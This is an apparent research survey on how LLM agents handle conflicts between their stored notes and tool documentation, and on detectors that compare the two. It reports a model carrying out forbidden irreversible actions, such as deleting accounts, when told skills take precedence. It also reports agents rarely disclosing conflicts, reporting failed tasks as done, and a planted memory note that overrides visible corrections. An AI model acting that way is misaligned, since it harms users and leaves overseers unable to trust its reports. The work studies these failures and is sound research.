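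More capable models followed the advice about as often as weaker ones, so their success rates fell further. On tasks where the models followed the advice, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while the small Gemma-4-E4B's fell from 23.4% to 21.3%. The researchers had chosen these 77 tasks because memory affected their outcome, which may exaggerate the losses. But in a second set of 231 tasks chosen without regard to outcome, wrong advice lowered the success rates of the four models tested by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points.

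One group in the second set is the closest test here of a conflict between experience and an execution outcome. The website displays an explicit correction, but the note includes an instruction to ignore it. Success fell from 25.0% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 23.2% to zero for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent's own notes would rarely contain such an instruction, so the result shows how far a note can override a visible correction but not how often this happens. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the agents noticed the contradiction or told anyone.

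Agents can also fail to follow written procedures when other text conflicts with them. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a skill, which is a set of written instructions for one type of task, together with a retrieved text. For example, a skill for vegan cooking might come with a classic tiramisu recipe that includes eggs. Across 1,271 tasks, 25.7% of answers were valid under the skill when the text partly conflicted with it, compared with 78.2% when the text repeated the skill's requirements and 72.8% when it added compatible information.

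With the skill alone, however, only 32.7% of answers were valid. The conflicting text therefore lowered that share by about seven percentage points compared with no text, and most of the larger gap between compatible and conflicting text exists because compatible text helps.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at when the conflict takes effect in four open models. At each step t of the answer they calculated

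m(t) = s(Y⁺) − s(Y⁻)

where s is a score based on the log-probability that the model gives to a set of answers, Y⁺ contains the valid answers, and Y⁻ those that the retrieved text supports but the skill forbids. The difference in m between a supportive and a conflicting text usually peaked after only three or four tokens (words or parts of words). By then the model has not had room to write a sentence about the conflict.

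This study compares documentation that is correct by design with conflicting reference text, rather than with an outcome the agent observed. It measures only the model's answer, not whether the model noticed the conflict or disclosed it.

### Which source wins, and who hears about it

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested conflicts between a skill and a stored memory about the user in 52 scenarios. In one, the memory records that the user's software goes to an old server, while the skill requires a new one. The other scenarios concern the format of a reply, the procedure for a task, or permission to do something. Three open models attempted each scenario three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,383 completed runs.

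The table gives the share of decided runs in which the model followed the skill, first without further guidance and then with a directive that skills take absolute precedence:

| Model | Fact | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

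The models did not always follow the same source, and the order of the two texts also affected which one they followed. When Pandey moved the skill closer to the user's request, all three models followed it more often on facts and procedures, by 6 to 28 points. On format, the two Llama models followed it less often, and Pandey has no explanation for this.

The directive worked on the two larger models, but it also led GPT-OSS-20B to do irreversible things that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts. The model usually refused to do these things without the directive but went ahead in 90% of runs with it, although the directive did not mention safety or permissions.

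The model rarely told the user about the conflict. It mentioned it in 5.1% of runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. These figures come from a search for specific phrases, which can miss disclosures worded differently.

Pandey's explanation is that a bare tool call leaves no room to mention the conflict. Of the 887 runs in which the model called a tool, 876 contained no other text. This explains many of the omissions, but not all of them. In the other 11 runs, the model wrote text alongside its call, so doing so was possible. The conflict also went unmentioned in 354 of the 506 runs that contained text, although some of these were format tasks in which the user wanted a single sentence.

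The test also recorded only one response per run, but most agents write a closing message after their tools return and could disclose the conflict there. The 89.0% figure may therefore be too high for these agents, though the low warning rate in Yang and colleagues' final answers suggests that many would still not disclose it.

A skill is documentation, and a stored memory reaches the model in much the same way as experience, though it describes the user rather than the agent's own calls. Pandey measures preference rather than accuracy because no outcome shows which source is right.

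### Relying on the model as detector or resolver

A system without a separate detector, the part that decides whether two pieces of knowledge conflict, depends on the agent to report conflicts. Its silence is then weak evidence that there was none. Suppose that 20% of tasks involve a conflict, that the agent discloses 11% of conflicts, as in Pandey's test, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the agent reports nothing, the probability of a conflict is still

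(0.2 × 0.89) / (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

The wording of an agent's report may not help the user spot out-of-date experience either. In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues found that agents reported failed tasks as done and described valid and out-of-date experience in the same way.

A program that reads the agent's reasoning could catch some of the conflicts that the agent leaves out of its final message. It would have caught most of the wrong calculations by the two Qwen3 models, but few of those by models whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning. It would also need to ignore the doubts that agents express about correct results.

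Even a separate checking model needs the relevant facts. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research system whose tools worked correctly but left details such as search limits out of their printed output. In one test, the checking models accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90, but rejected them every time when the output included the missing facts. A silent failure also leaves out information, so a better checking model would not help unless something also read the stored state. Deciding whether two given texts contradict each other is a narrower task that a language model can do outside the agent's run.

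The case against letting the agent decide which source to act on is stronger. Its choice can depend on the order of the texts or on a user's insistence, neither of which is evidence about the tool. General warnings help, but they can also make the agent distrust good information. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to verify its memory before acting, wrong notes did 17.2 points less damage, but correct notes helped by 11.0 points less. Lyu and colleagues recommend building fixed identity and permission checks into the tool or its API, so that they apply whatever the model concludes.

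## Detecting conflict by comparing texts

A detector that runs separately from the agent needs two texts to compare, one of which is the documentation. The agent or another program has to write the other based on an execution outcome, because the outcome itself records an event and doesn't state how the tool works.

### From an outcome to a sentence

The success message in the priority example is the same for either number, so it doesn't contradict either version of the reference page. The agent gets evidence about the scale only if it reads the task back and sees "Highest".

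A typical note would be "Priority 4 is the highest," whereas a careful record would be "On 3 March, through the sync interface, I sent 4 for one new task, and the task then showed as Highest." The typical note has no date or version, so a reader can't tell whether it is older than the current page. It also leaves out the interface and doesn't show whether it is based on one trial or fifty.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes this loss formally. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson from a history H is justified, and sc(m) the situations that a note m covers as written. The note is too broad if

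sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

meaning that it covers at least one situation that the history doesn't support. Suppose the lesson holds only in the original situation c₀ and does harm elsewhere. An agent that follows a full note exactly never does harm. With a note that omits the situation, its rate of harmful actions rises to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new case x differs from the original one.

A note that is too broad can also make a detector report a false conflict, because it seems to contradict documents about other interfaces. But the full record is harder to compare with the documentation page, because the record describes one event while the page states a rule, and a program may treat the two as unrelated.

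### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how one text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, which is labeled neutral. In an example from *Natural Language Inference*, a guide from the Sentence Transformers software library, the premise that a man is inspecting a uniform contradicts the hypothesis that he is sleeping.

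An NLI detector works in four steps:

1. A program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one input.
2. The model reads them together and returns three scores, z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction.
3. The program converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For contradiction, P(C) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c)).
4. The program reports a conflict if P(C) reaches a chosen threshold.

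A lower threshold catches more conflicts but raises more false alarms.

The order of the texts matters for entailment. "A man is eating pizza" entails "A man eats something", but not the reverse. Order shouldn't matter for contradiction. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) argued that a sound model should be about as accurate on contradictions after a swap. But in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), a test with mathematical sentences, language models judged about a tenth of the contradictory pairs differently when the order was swapped.

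A detector can therefore score both orders and take the maximum:

s(a, b) = max(P(C | a, b), P(C | b, a))

If the two scores differ widely, the model has either missed a contradiction in one order or raised a false alarm in the other. Taking the maximum treats the difference as a missed contradiction. This makes sense when an undetected conflict does more harm than an unnecessary check, but it can increase false alarms. If each order raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless pairs, taking the maximum can raise one on up to 10%.

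This table applies the method to the priority example. The contradiction probabilities are invented, and the threshold is 0.65:

| Document | Agent's note | Document first | Note first | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Priority 1 is the highest." | "Priority 4 is the highest." | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "Priority 1 is the highest." | "Sent 4, task showed Highest." | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "In the application, priority 1 is the highest." | "In the sync interface, priority 4 is the highest." | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

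The detector reports a conflict only for "Priority 4 is the highest". It would have missed this conflict if it had scored the pair only with the document first, or if it had averaged the scores from the two orders. It misses the conflict with "Sent 4, task showed Highest" because that note doesn't state a rule. It correctly reports no conflict for the pair that names two interfaces. But without the interface names, that pair would be identical to the one in the top row, and the detector would report a conflict between two true statements, which no choice of threshold can prevent.

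### Keyword checks

A keyword check looks for opposed words in two texts on the same subject. It first confirms that the texts share enough words. It then looks for a negation in only one of them, such as "not" or "never", for antonyms such as "highest" and "lowest", and for opposed phrases such as "is required" and "is optional". The check is fast, and a developer can see exactly which words triggered it.

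A check that looks for opposed words catches the conflict between "Users can reopen archived tasks" and "Users cannot reopen archived tasks". It misses the conflict between "Priority 1 is the highest" and "Priority 4 is the highest" because they contain no opposed words. It also wrongly flags "Priority 1 is the highest" and "Priority 4 is the lowest", which agree but contain the antonyms "highest" and "lowest".

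Real documents can also conflict without using opposed words. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two University of South Florida policies that require different forms for the same report of discrimination. Of the 104 contradictions that Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted in invented legal documents for *LegalWiz*, only 26 directly reversed a statement. The others concerned details like dates, numbers, procedures or who had issued a rule. A list of opposed words can therefore miss many contradictions, although these proportions don't show how common each kind is in practice, because a language model wrote the contradictions and picked the kind each time.

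*PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) combines six signals, with the NLI model and the keyword check each given a fifth of the total weight.

### How accurate NLI models are

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real conflicts, and recall is the share of real conflicts that it reports. In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) measured both for two NLI models and several language models that are now old.

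The researchers used a language model to write texts supporting different answers to the same question, such as two different winners of a television contest. A pair of texts counted as an answer conflict if their answers differed and as no conflict if they matched. In a second test, each text contained four facts, and one to three of them differed from those in the other text. The researchers call these factoid conflicts.

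They also compared two ways of reading the probabilities. Under the strict rule, contradiction must be more likely than both entailment and neutral. Under the loose rule, it only has to be more likely than entailment. All figures are percentages:

| Model and rule | Answer conflicts in sentences, precision / recall | Answer conflicts in paragraphs, precision / recall | Factoid conflicts found when one / two / three facts differ |
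|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller NLI model, strict | 96.6 / 70.2 | 98.8 / 42.5 | 21.1 / 48.0 / 65.7 |
| Smaller NLI model, loose | 95.6 / 82.3 | 98.3 / 54.8 | 21.9 / 48.0 / 66.7 |
| Larger NLI model, strict | 96.8 / 71.9 | 98.9 / 62.5 | 54.4 / 87.0 / 97.1 |
| Larger NLI model, loose | 86.0 / 91.9 | 93.1 / 88.8 | 71.9 / 94.5 / 100.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.8 / 65.6 | 93.9 / 71.4 | 70.6 / 98.0 / 97.1 |

Under the strict rule, nearly every conflict the NLI models flagged was real, but the models missed about 30% of the conflicts between sentences and a larger share of those between paragraphs. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because NLI models learn from single sentences. The loose rule raised the larger model's recall on sentences by 20 points and lowered its precision by about 11.

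Conflicts were hardest to detect when the texts differed in a single fact, as they would after a small change to a tool. Similar wording around that fact helped. When the researchers rewrote a text, changing little besides the answer, the larger model found 81.9% of the conflicts under the strict rule, compared with 67.2% for texts written independently.

### Language models and hybrid detectors

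The non-conflicting pairs in *ECON* support the same answer, so most of them agree. In real documentation, most pairs a detector compares cover the same subject but neither agree nor conflict, and these cause more false alarms than pairs that agree. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge pairs of texts. In one dataset, it wrongly reported a conflict for 30.7% of the pairs where the evidence didn't settle the claim, compared with 11.3% of those where the evidence supported it.

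Other studies have compared several types of detector on document collections. Mantravadi and colleagues used detectors to look for contradictions between their legal documents. Sami and colleagues planted contradictions in a local government's staff policies. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid detector on passages into which GPT-4o had inserted conflicts.

| Study | Detector | Precision | Recall |
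|---|---|---|---|
| Mantravadi and colleagues | NLI model | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| Mantravadi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 88.2% |
| Mantravadi and colleagues | NLI model and GPT-4o combined | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| Sami and colleagues | NLI model | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Sami and colleagues | GPT-5.1, clauses alone | 73.6% | 81.0% |
| Sami and colleagues | GPT-5.1, clauses with surrounding text | 93.8% | 76.0% |
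| Wang and colleagues | Small classifier and GPT-4o-mini combined | 92.1% | 85.6% |
| Zahweh and colleagues, on revised PDF documents | GPT-4o-mini | 95.1% | 78.7% |

NLI models were highly precise in *ECON*, but not on these collections. In the legal documents, five out of six alarms from the NLI model were false. The rows from different studies aren't directly comparable, because contradictions were much rarer in some collections than in others. The recall figures for the legal documents may also be too high, since the test set contained only planted contradictions and pairs that at least one detector had reported.

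Mantravadi and colleagues combined their two models with the score

s = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂

where l₁ and l₂ are the verdicts of the NLI model and GPT-4o (1 for a contradiction, 0 otherwise) and the weights w₁ and w₂ are each model's confidence divided by the sum of both. The system reports a conflict when s is above 0.5. If the models disagree, this means that the more confident one wins. The combination doubled GPT-4o's precision, at the cost of about 12 points of recall.

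The method relies on the models' confidence being informative, which isn't always true. In tests by Zahweh and colleagues on two sets of sentence pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99 every time it reported a conflict, so their threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict.

ConflictRAG, a system built by Wang and colleagues, saves money by having a small classifier judge every pair of texts and passing a pair to GPT-4o-mini only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. On 5,000 pairs, this cut the cost from $34.00 to $12.80 and accuracy from 95.1% to 90.8%, compared with having GPT-4o-mini judge every pair. The classifier alone reached 89.2%, so GPT-4o-mini added only 1.6 points while handling 27% of the pairs. This suggests that the classifier was confident in most of its mistakes.

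The system also did worse on conflicts that arise naturally from ambiguous questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 88.7% on the inserted conflicts and 83.4% on the natural ones.

Newer small models score higher when the texts address the same question. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had F1 scores between 90% and 97% on five question-answering datasets. Its lowest recall, 81.6%, was on the dataset where it had its highest precision, 99.7%.

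### Short notes and missing knowledge

An agent's notes are usually much shorter than a policy or an encyclopedia passage, and some detectors would filter them out before comparing texts. Mantravadi and colleagues discard sentences of fewer than ten words, and Sami and colleagues discard clauses of fewer than 15 characters. These filters remove headings and stray numbers from long documents, but they would also remove notes such as "Priority 4 is the highest" (five words) and "4 = highest" (11 characters).

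Notes that get through may still confuse an NLI model. *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (2022) reports errors on grammatically incomplete German sentences. For example, the model labelled a complaint that a sheet felt unpleasant and the short review "Fits perfectly!" as contradictory, although both can be true. That model is old, but the risk is easy to avoid if the agent writes full sentences that name the tool, the field and the value.

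Even then, a note and a manual may differ by only one number. When GPT-4o-mini missed a conflict in the PDF documents, the two passages were typically identical except for one name or number. The model noticed the difference but dismissed it as unimportant. This seems to contradict the finding in *ECON* that such pairs are easier to detect. The results may differ because the texts in *ECON* were built around a question, so the differing detail was the answer, while a PDF passage contains many details and doesn't indicate which ones matter. A detector for tool documentation should therefore check whether the two texts give different values for the same field.

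Detecting other conflicts requires knowledge that neither text contains. Suppose a manual says that weekdays follow the crontab convention, and the agent's note says that day 0 is Monday. These conflict because day 0 is Sunday in crontab, a standard format for scheduling jobs on Unix systems. Zahweh and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini detected 75.2% of explicit real contradictions from Wikipedia but only 53.6% of those that required reasoning.

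### Statements that hold under different conditions

Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if there is a situation where both apply and no single course of action can satisfy both. The first condition excludes rules that look incompatible but never apply to the same case. For example, a leave policy for professors doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because nobody has to follow both.

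NLI models are poorly prepared to distinguish texts that contradict each other from texts about different things. Their training examples are usually labelled on the assumption that both texts describe the same situation. For example, "a man inspects a uniform" and "a man is asleep" contradict each other only if they describe the same man at the same time. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models trained on such examples do much worse at recognising contradictions when the two texts may be about different things.

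Surrounding text helps a language model work out when a rule applies. When Sami and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the five clauses before and after each clause it was checking, its false alarms fell from 29 to 5, often because a neighbouring clause contained an exception, but it also found five fewer of the 100 planted contradictions. A note in a memory file has no surrounding text to explain it, so the agent would have to store the interface, version and date with it.

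When experience is out of date, a detector that takes dates into account might report no conflict, because "In March, 4 was the highest" and "1 is now the highest" can both be true. The agent would then have no warning against using the old number. The detector needs to check whether the two statements lead to different answers for the current task, rather than whether both can be true.

Adding such conditions to the question can cause a detector to miss conflicts. One of the judges that Zahweh and colleagues built had to confirm that both texts concerned the same entity, period and attribute and gave incompatible values. It found 86.3% of conflicts when the new passage contained one claim, but only 52.0% when it contained six, because it tended to compare only one pair of claims. A detector with such strict conditions should split texts into single claims before comparing them.

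### The cost of comparing every pair

A collection of M statements contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,755 clauses in the local government's policies make 1,539,135 pairs. An agent only has to compare its notes with the documentation, but 200 notes and 500 documented statements still make 100,000 pairs. At the rate in the ConflictRAG test, having GPT-4o-mini judge all of them would cost about $680. Scoring each pair in both orders with an NLI model would take 200,000 runs.

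Detectors therefore compare only texts that seem related. Sami and colleagues paired each clause with the 25 most similar to it, which left about 31,000 pairs. GPT-5 mini narrowed these to 490, which GPT-5.1 then examined closely. The first two steps had by then removed eight of the 100 planted contradictions.

Comparing texts by similarity can miss contradictions that use different words. In the Wikipedia test, only 84.2% of the real contradictions were similar enough to reach the judge, and the judge missed some of those, so the system would have caught 59.5% overall. Sami and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model write a sentence contradicting each clause, and then favouring clauses that resembled that sentence. For planted contradictions, this raised the share with a correct clause in the top 20 results from 81% to 88%.

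An agent's tool calls offer a simpler filter, since each one names a tool and its fields. A program could compare a new note about the "priority" field only with that field's documentation. It would do this when the agent saves the note and again if the documentation changes.

### Documents and execution logs

All the accuracy figures above come from comparing one written text with another. No public benchmark appears to test whether a detector can tell if a document conflicts with an execution log.

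The closest work, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), treats a tool's published description as a contract and checks the program against it. The audit covered 34 data-changing tools in four agent benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. It also found a tool in a clinical benchmark that returns a message saying each write was carried out, although the benchmark by design writes nothing. An execution log from that tool would agree with its description, so comparing the two texts would reveal no conflict.

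*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares tool descriptions with source code instead of logs. Its detector, DCIChecker, gives a language model two prompts, one to judge whether the description matches the code and one to look for inconsistencies. The model may miss subtle differences if it only checks for agreement, and may see bad intentions where there are none if it looks for problems. An agent that uses a commercial service usually can't read the code, so it would have to apply the same two checks to its notes and the replies it received.

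## Detecting conflict by comparing recommended actions and combining signals

A recommendation-level check tests whether two texts would lead the agent to take different actions, whatever their wording. It carries the most weight of the six signals in PRECEPT, the agent system that Shahmansoori published in March 2026.

### How PRECEPT stores and compares knowledge

PRECEPT keeps what it knows in four stores:

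| Store | Contents | How the agent finds an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Static knowledge | Documents loaded before the agent starts work | Similarity to the task |
| Dynamic experience | Information gathered while the agent runs | Similarity to the task, with a filter on labels |
| Episodic memory | Records of past tasks | Similarity to the steps taken |
| Learned rules | Solutions that worked | Exact match |

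A learned rule works like a dictionary entry. Its key is the full combination of condition codes for a task, such as "R-482+SH-701" for a shipment with two problems, and its value is the solution that worked. The agent looks up the key and gets the solution without a language model having to interpret it.

For each task, the agent identifies the conditions, retrieves matching entries, combines the rules if several apply, checks for conflicts, acts, and records the outcome. The detector runs after retrieval and before the action. It compares every retrieved document with every retrieved item of dynamic experience and passes any conflict to the resolver, which selects which of the two to act on. This limits the comparisons to knowledge that seems relevant to the task, but the detector will report the same conflict every time the agent retrieves the same two texts.

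### Comparing actions

Shahmansoori's recommendation-level check looks for three patterns:

- The document dismisses a problem with a phrase such as "can be ignored" or "proceed normally", while experience prescribes an action with a phrase such as "strategy is" or "solution:".
- Both texts mention the same condition code but give different advice.
- Both texts explicitly name a solution, and the solutions differ.

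The examples below show how comparing actions differs from comparing statements. In the priority rows, the user has asked for the highest priority. The shipping row uses a code and a port from Shahmansoori's tests.

| Document | Agent's note | Action from the document | Action from the note | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Priority 1 is the highest." | "Sent 4, task showed Highest." | Send 1 | Send 4 | Yes |
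| "Warning R-482 can be ignored." | "R-482: solution: ningbo." | Keep the planned port | Ship through Ningbo | Yes |
| "Urgency falls from 1 to 4." | "Never send 4 for an urgent task, send 1." | Send 1 | Send 1 | No |
| "Priority is an integer from 1 to 4." | "Priority 4 is the highest." | None | Send 4 | Unknown |

An NLI model may label the shipping pair neutral, because the warning can be harmless and the route through Ningbo can also work. But the agent can't both keep the planned port and change it. The texts about falling urgency can look like a conflict because they share few words and only one contains "never", but they lead to the same call.

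In general, let a_D(x) be the action that the document supports for a task x, and a_E(x) the action that experience supports. The sources conflict on x if both apply to x and

a_D(x) ≠ a_E(x)

The result depends on the user's request. If the user only wants to rename a task, a disagreement about priorities has no effect, so the detector can ignore it. The test also catches a dated note such as "In March, 4 was the highest" when the current page supports sending 1.

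### Extracting conditions and actions

To apply this test, a program has to identify when each piece of advice applies and which action it recommends. PRECEPT's tests make this easy by supplying the condition codes, such as ASIA for a region or FAST for a delivery speed, and a short list of possible solutions. PRECEPT learns which solution belongs to which codes, but it doesn't discover new codes in ordinary text. A developer would also have to sort quantities such as 50 kg and 500 kg into ranges before PRECEPT could use them in a key.

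Ordinary documents rarely contain such codes, so a program has to extract the conditions from prose. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, did this for 12 Chinese medical guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. A language model rewrites each recommendation as a rule

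C ⇒ A

where C is a condition on the patient and A is an action, such as prescribing or avoiding a drug. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can hold together, then compares the rules. Two rules conflict if some patient could meet both conditions and one rule allows a treatment that the other prohibits.

For example, one rule recommends the drug for patients with type 2 diabetes and reduced kidney function, and another advises against it for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. The rules conflict only for patients with all three problems. After correcting the extracted rules by hand, Xie and Du found 2,442 conflicts of this kind, in which the conditions partly overlap, and 37 in which two rules gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients. A detector that looks only for identical conditions would have missed nearly all the conflicts.

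They also compared their program with four language models on 226 pairs of rules, 97 of which conflicted:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 75.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Extracted rules and solver | 82.6% | 89.8% |

The language models tended to label conflicting rules as merely related or neutral, as an NLI model might with the shipping pair. The language models tested are no longer current. The comparison also favours the solver, because Xie and Du built the test from their own program's output and had experts correct it. The test was therefore unlikely to include conflicts the program had missed.

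Extraction was less reliable. An expert checked 565 rules and found that the language model had extracted 80.1% correctly. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation in a section headed "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients. An agent's note becomes too broad in the same way when it omits the interface or version it applies to.

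Tool documentation should be easier to convert into a recommended action, since a call already names the tool and the field, and the action is the value to put in that field. But the check needs a particular value to compare, so it can't be used when the documentation gives only a range, as in the last row of the table of examples.

### When different advice is not a conflict

A missing condition can cause a false alarm here too. As Xu and colleagues point out, day 0 is Monday in Python's weekday function and Sunday in JavaScript's, so a note that doesn't name its language will seem to conflict with the other language's manual.

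PRECEPT's condition codes don't fully prevent this. Shahmansoori describes the same-code pattern as one in which the codes overlap, so they needn't be identical. But in the shipping tests, combinations that share codes often have unrelated solutions. Three combinations might all include R-482, with Ningbo correct for two and Hamburg for the third. A correct document about one combination and correct experience with another could then match the pattern. Comparing whole combinations would avoid this false alarm but miss partial overlaps like those in the medical guidelines. A detector with access to the current task can do better by checking whether that task meets both conditions.

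Sometimes several actions are acceptable. A meeting can have many participants, so two records that name different people may both be right, but it has only one start time. A system described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) looks for records with the same subject and field but different values, and checks only fields labeled as having a single value. Someone has to label those fields correctly, since the system skips any field without the label.

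A detector that matches only set phrases can also report a conflict where none exists. Given "The response body can be ignored" and "Solution: retry with a new token", it could conclude that one text dismisses a problem and the other solves it. The two are compatible, because the first is only advice about reading a reply.

A reported conflict shouldn't lead directly to deletion. *Mental Model Management* (2026) proposes recording it as a problem to repair. Its example is a pair of notes about large mutations, which are large random changes made during a search for a better solution. According to one note, they improve exploration, and according to the other, they can reduce performance. Both may be true, and the repair is to add when each one holds.

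### The weighted vote

PRECEPT combines the recommendation-level check with five other signals. An NLI model and a keyword check compare the two texts. An age signal flags information that may be stale, and an evidence signal uses counts of confirmations and failures. A developer can also add a language model's vote.

| Signal | Raw weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-level check | 0.50 | 33.3% |
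| NLI model | 0.30 | 20.0% |
| Keyword check | 0.30 | 20.0% |
| Age | 0.15 | 10.0% |
| Evidence counts | 0.15 | 10.0% |
| Language model's vote | 0.10 | 6.7% |

The score for a pair of texts is

S = Σ wᵢvᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is a signal's raw weight, vᵢ is 1 if it votes for a conflict and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its confidence. The detector reports a conflict if S is at least 0.30.

Suppose the NLI model, the keyword check and the recommendation-level check all vote for a conflict with a confidence of 0.5, and the other signals don't. The raw weights add up to 1.50, so

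S = (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5) / 1.50 = 0.55 / 1.50 ≈ 0.367

and the detector reports a conflict. Without the recommendation-level check's vote, the score would be 0.30 / 1.50 = 0.20, which is too low.

Under a separate rule, the detector reports a conflict whatever the score if any single signal votes for one with a confidence of at least 0.60. A language model's vote at 0.60 adds only 0.04 to S, but it is enough to trigger this rule.

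The weights therefore affect the result only when every vote is below 0.60. In that case, S reaches 0.30 only if the weighted votes add up to at least 0.45, so the signals that vote for a conflict need a combined raw weight of more than 0.75 (0.45 / 0.60). If the recommendation-level check votes for a conflict, the NLI model, the keyword check, or both age and evidence counts must also do so. If it doesn't, at least four of the other five signals must vote for one.

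Shahmansoori gives the recommendation-level check the largest weight because NLI and similarity measures often miss contradictory actions in short operational texts. Shahmansoori argues that the NLI model and the keyword check together outweigh it (0.60 against 0.50), so it doesn't dominate the vote. That is true of the weighted score, but under the single-vote rule any signal can decide the result.

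The single-vote rule makes sense if a missed conflict is costly, but it lets false alarms accumulate. Suppose each of the six signals wrongly gives a confident vote on 5% of harmless pairs, and that their mistakes are independent. The detector would then raise a false alarm on

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

of those pairs. Signals that make the same mistakes would produce fewer false alarms in total, but the detector would still do no better than its worst signal.

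The language model's vote has the smallest weight, but the weights may matter little. Shahmansoori's experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which was at least 85% confident in every conflict it reported in tests by Zahweh and colleagues. If it were as confident when voting in PRECEPT, every conflict it reported would trigger the single-vote rule.

Age and evidence counts can indicate whether a source is likely to be wrong, but not whether two sources disagree. For example, an old manual and a recent note may both advise sending 1. Because the single-vote rule applies to any signal, a confident vote based on age alone would count as a conflict between them. The agent would send 1 either way, but PRECEPT would also lower its estimate of one source's reliability. Age and evidence counts would be more useful in the resolver, after another signal has shown that the sources disagree.

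### What the detection counts can support

Shahmansoori tested the detector by planting wrong documents in two sets of simulated tasks, one about shipping and one about connecting software services. For each combination of conditions, the planted document recommended a real option that was wrong in that case, such as the payment service Stripe where PayPal was correct. There were 20 runs with these documents and 20 without.

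The detector reported between 73 and 472 conflicts per run with planted documents and none without them. Shahmansoori takes this as confirmation that the detector responds to genuine conflicts.

The runs without planted documents gave the detector no documents for experience to contradict, so finding zero conflicts there doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require correct documents, and every planted document was wrong. A program that reported a conflict for every pair it received would also have found many conflicts in the runs with planted documents and none in the runs without them.

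The larger numbers are also hard to interpret. A shipping run had four combinations of conditions and 16 tasks, and a software run had six combinations and 24 tasks. Even 73 conflicts would mean at least three per task, so the detector must have counted many disagreements more than once. Some of the reports may also have been false alarms between combinations that share codes. Shahmansoori doesn't report how many pairs the detector compared or which signals caused the alarms, so we can't tell from the counts what share of conflicts it found or whether the recommendation-level check deserves its weight.

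The agent's success on the tasks can't settle this either, because PRECEPT can also find the right solution through its learned rules.

A better test would include many documents that are right. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) built such a collection from open-source Java projects, with 71 pairs in which the documentation and code disagree and 814 in which they agree. The disagreements are real errors that developers later corrected. Because agreeing pairs are far more common, a detector that found 90% of the conflicts and raised false alarms on 10% of the other pairs would report more false conflicts (about 81) than real ones (about 64).

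Their detector, CASCADE, compares documentation with behaviour by running the code. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes tests based on the documentation, and CASCADE runs them on the existing code.
2. If a test fails, the model writes new code from the same documentation, and CASCADE runs the tests again.
3. CASCADE reports a conflict only if the new code passes a test that the existing code failed, and fails none that the existing code passed.

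The new code guards against mistakes in the tests. If both versions fail, the model may have misread the documentation. In one case, the documentation wrongly described a text-matching function as ignoring capitalization. GPT-4.1-mini usually missed this error when Kiecker and colleagues asked whether the documentation and code were inconsistent, but it sometimes answered no when they asked whether the two were consistent. A language model's vote can therefore depend on how the question is worded.

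*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models flag ordinary code as inconsistent with its documentation. The test used 1,991 functions from 20 projects, with no planted errors. With standard prompts, GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91% of the functions, often only because the documentation left out a detail of the code. A model then sorted the differences it found into types, and a separate program discarded the mere omissions. This reduced the flagged share to 14–19%, and 63% of the remaining alarms were correct. An agent's notes will also contain details that a tool's manual omits, so a detector that compares the two needs a similar filter.

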